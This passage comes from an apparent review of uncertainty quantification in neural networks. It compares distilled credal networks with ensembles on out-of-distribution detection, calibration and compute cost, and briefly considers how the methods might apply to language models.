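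|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SVHN | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| VGG16, corrupted | 93.2 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 89.5 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted | 87.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 87.6 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-18, corrupted | 92.4 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

The distilled credal network leads the ensemble's MI by 1.1 to 9.0 percentage points. Its lead over the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction is at most 2.7 points and disappears in two of the six rows. In the fifth row, even the distilled softmax network does slightly better. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues do not report Hdiff for the ensembles' own credal sets, so their results do not show how much of the lead comes from the measure rather than distillation.

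They also distilled the same ensembles into networks that output a Dirichlet distribution. With ResNet-18, the credal and Dirichlet networks were almost equally accurate (92.93 and 92.95 per cent), which allows a closer comparison of the representations. The credal network's AUROC was 1.0 point higher on house numbers and 1.9 points higher on corrupted photographs, but the standard deviations across runs were 1.4 to 2.5 points. The networks also used different training temperatures and uncertainty measures.

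The extended version of *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds a test on the Camelyon17 slides, using the harder scanner split. On unfamiliar scanners, the distilled network's AUARC was 97.1 per cent when it rejected tiles by interval width, compared with 95.9 for the ensemble's epistemic score. With total uncertainty, the figures were 97.1 and 96.6. On familiar scanners, the networks differed by at most 0.3 points. The choice of measure may explain part of the larger gap, since replacing MI with interval width in the shared-prediction study raised the average AUARC on unfamiliar scanners by 0.4 points with the networks unchanged.

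The distilled network processed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 2.26 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds for the five members of the ensemble run one after another. But the user must first train the ensemble, and training the distilled network then takes about as long again. By these timings, the distilled network saves more computing time than its training adds only after about 75 million images. A user may still prefer it because it produces predictions faster or needs less memory, for instance on a portable device.

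Distillation also loses some accuracy and calibration. With VGG16, accuracy fell from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.5 to 6.7 per cent. If a clinic refers patients whenever the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of a review, it will refer too few when the network is overconfident. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues leave tasks with 100 or more classes to future work, because most probabilities are then close to zero and could make training unstable.

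Running more passes does not guarantee a useful epistemic score. In their VGG16 experiment, mutual information from ten dropout passes detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 51.4 per cent, while the entropy of the average prediction over the same passes reached 89.1 per cent. They suggest that the passes were too similar.

### Language models

The comparisons of distributions and credal sets described so far use image classifiers and, in some of the work on measures, smaller data sets outside image recognition. Hofman and colleagues illustrate the flexibility of their software with case studies that include language models, and they say principled uncertainty methods are largely unexplored for these models.

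The results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models. A multiple-choice question with four options is an ordinary classification task, so a user could compute all six measures from several models' answers. In open-ended text, each step is a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, which is too many to compute GH exactly. Differently worded answers can also mean the same thing, so intervals for individual tokens could be wide even when all the models agree on the answer.
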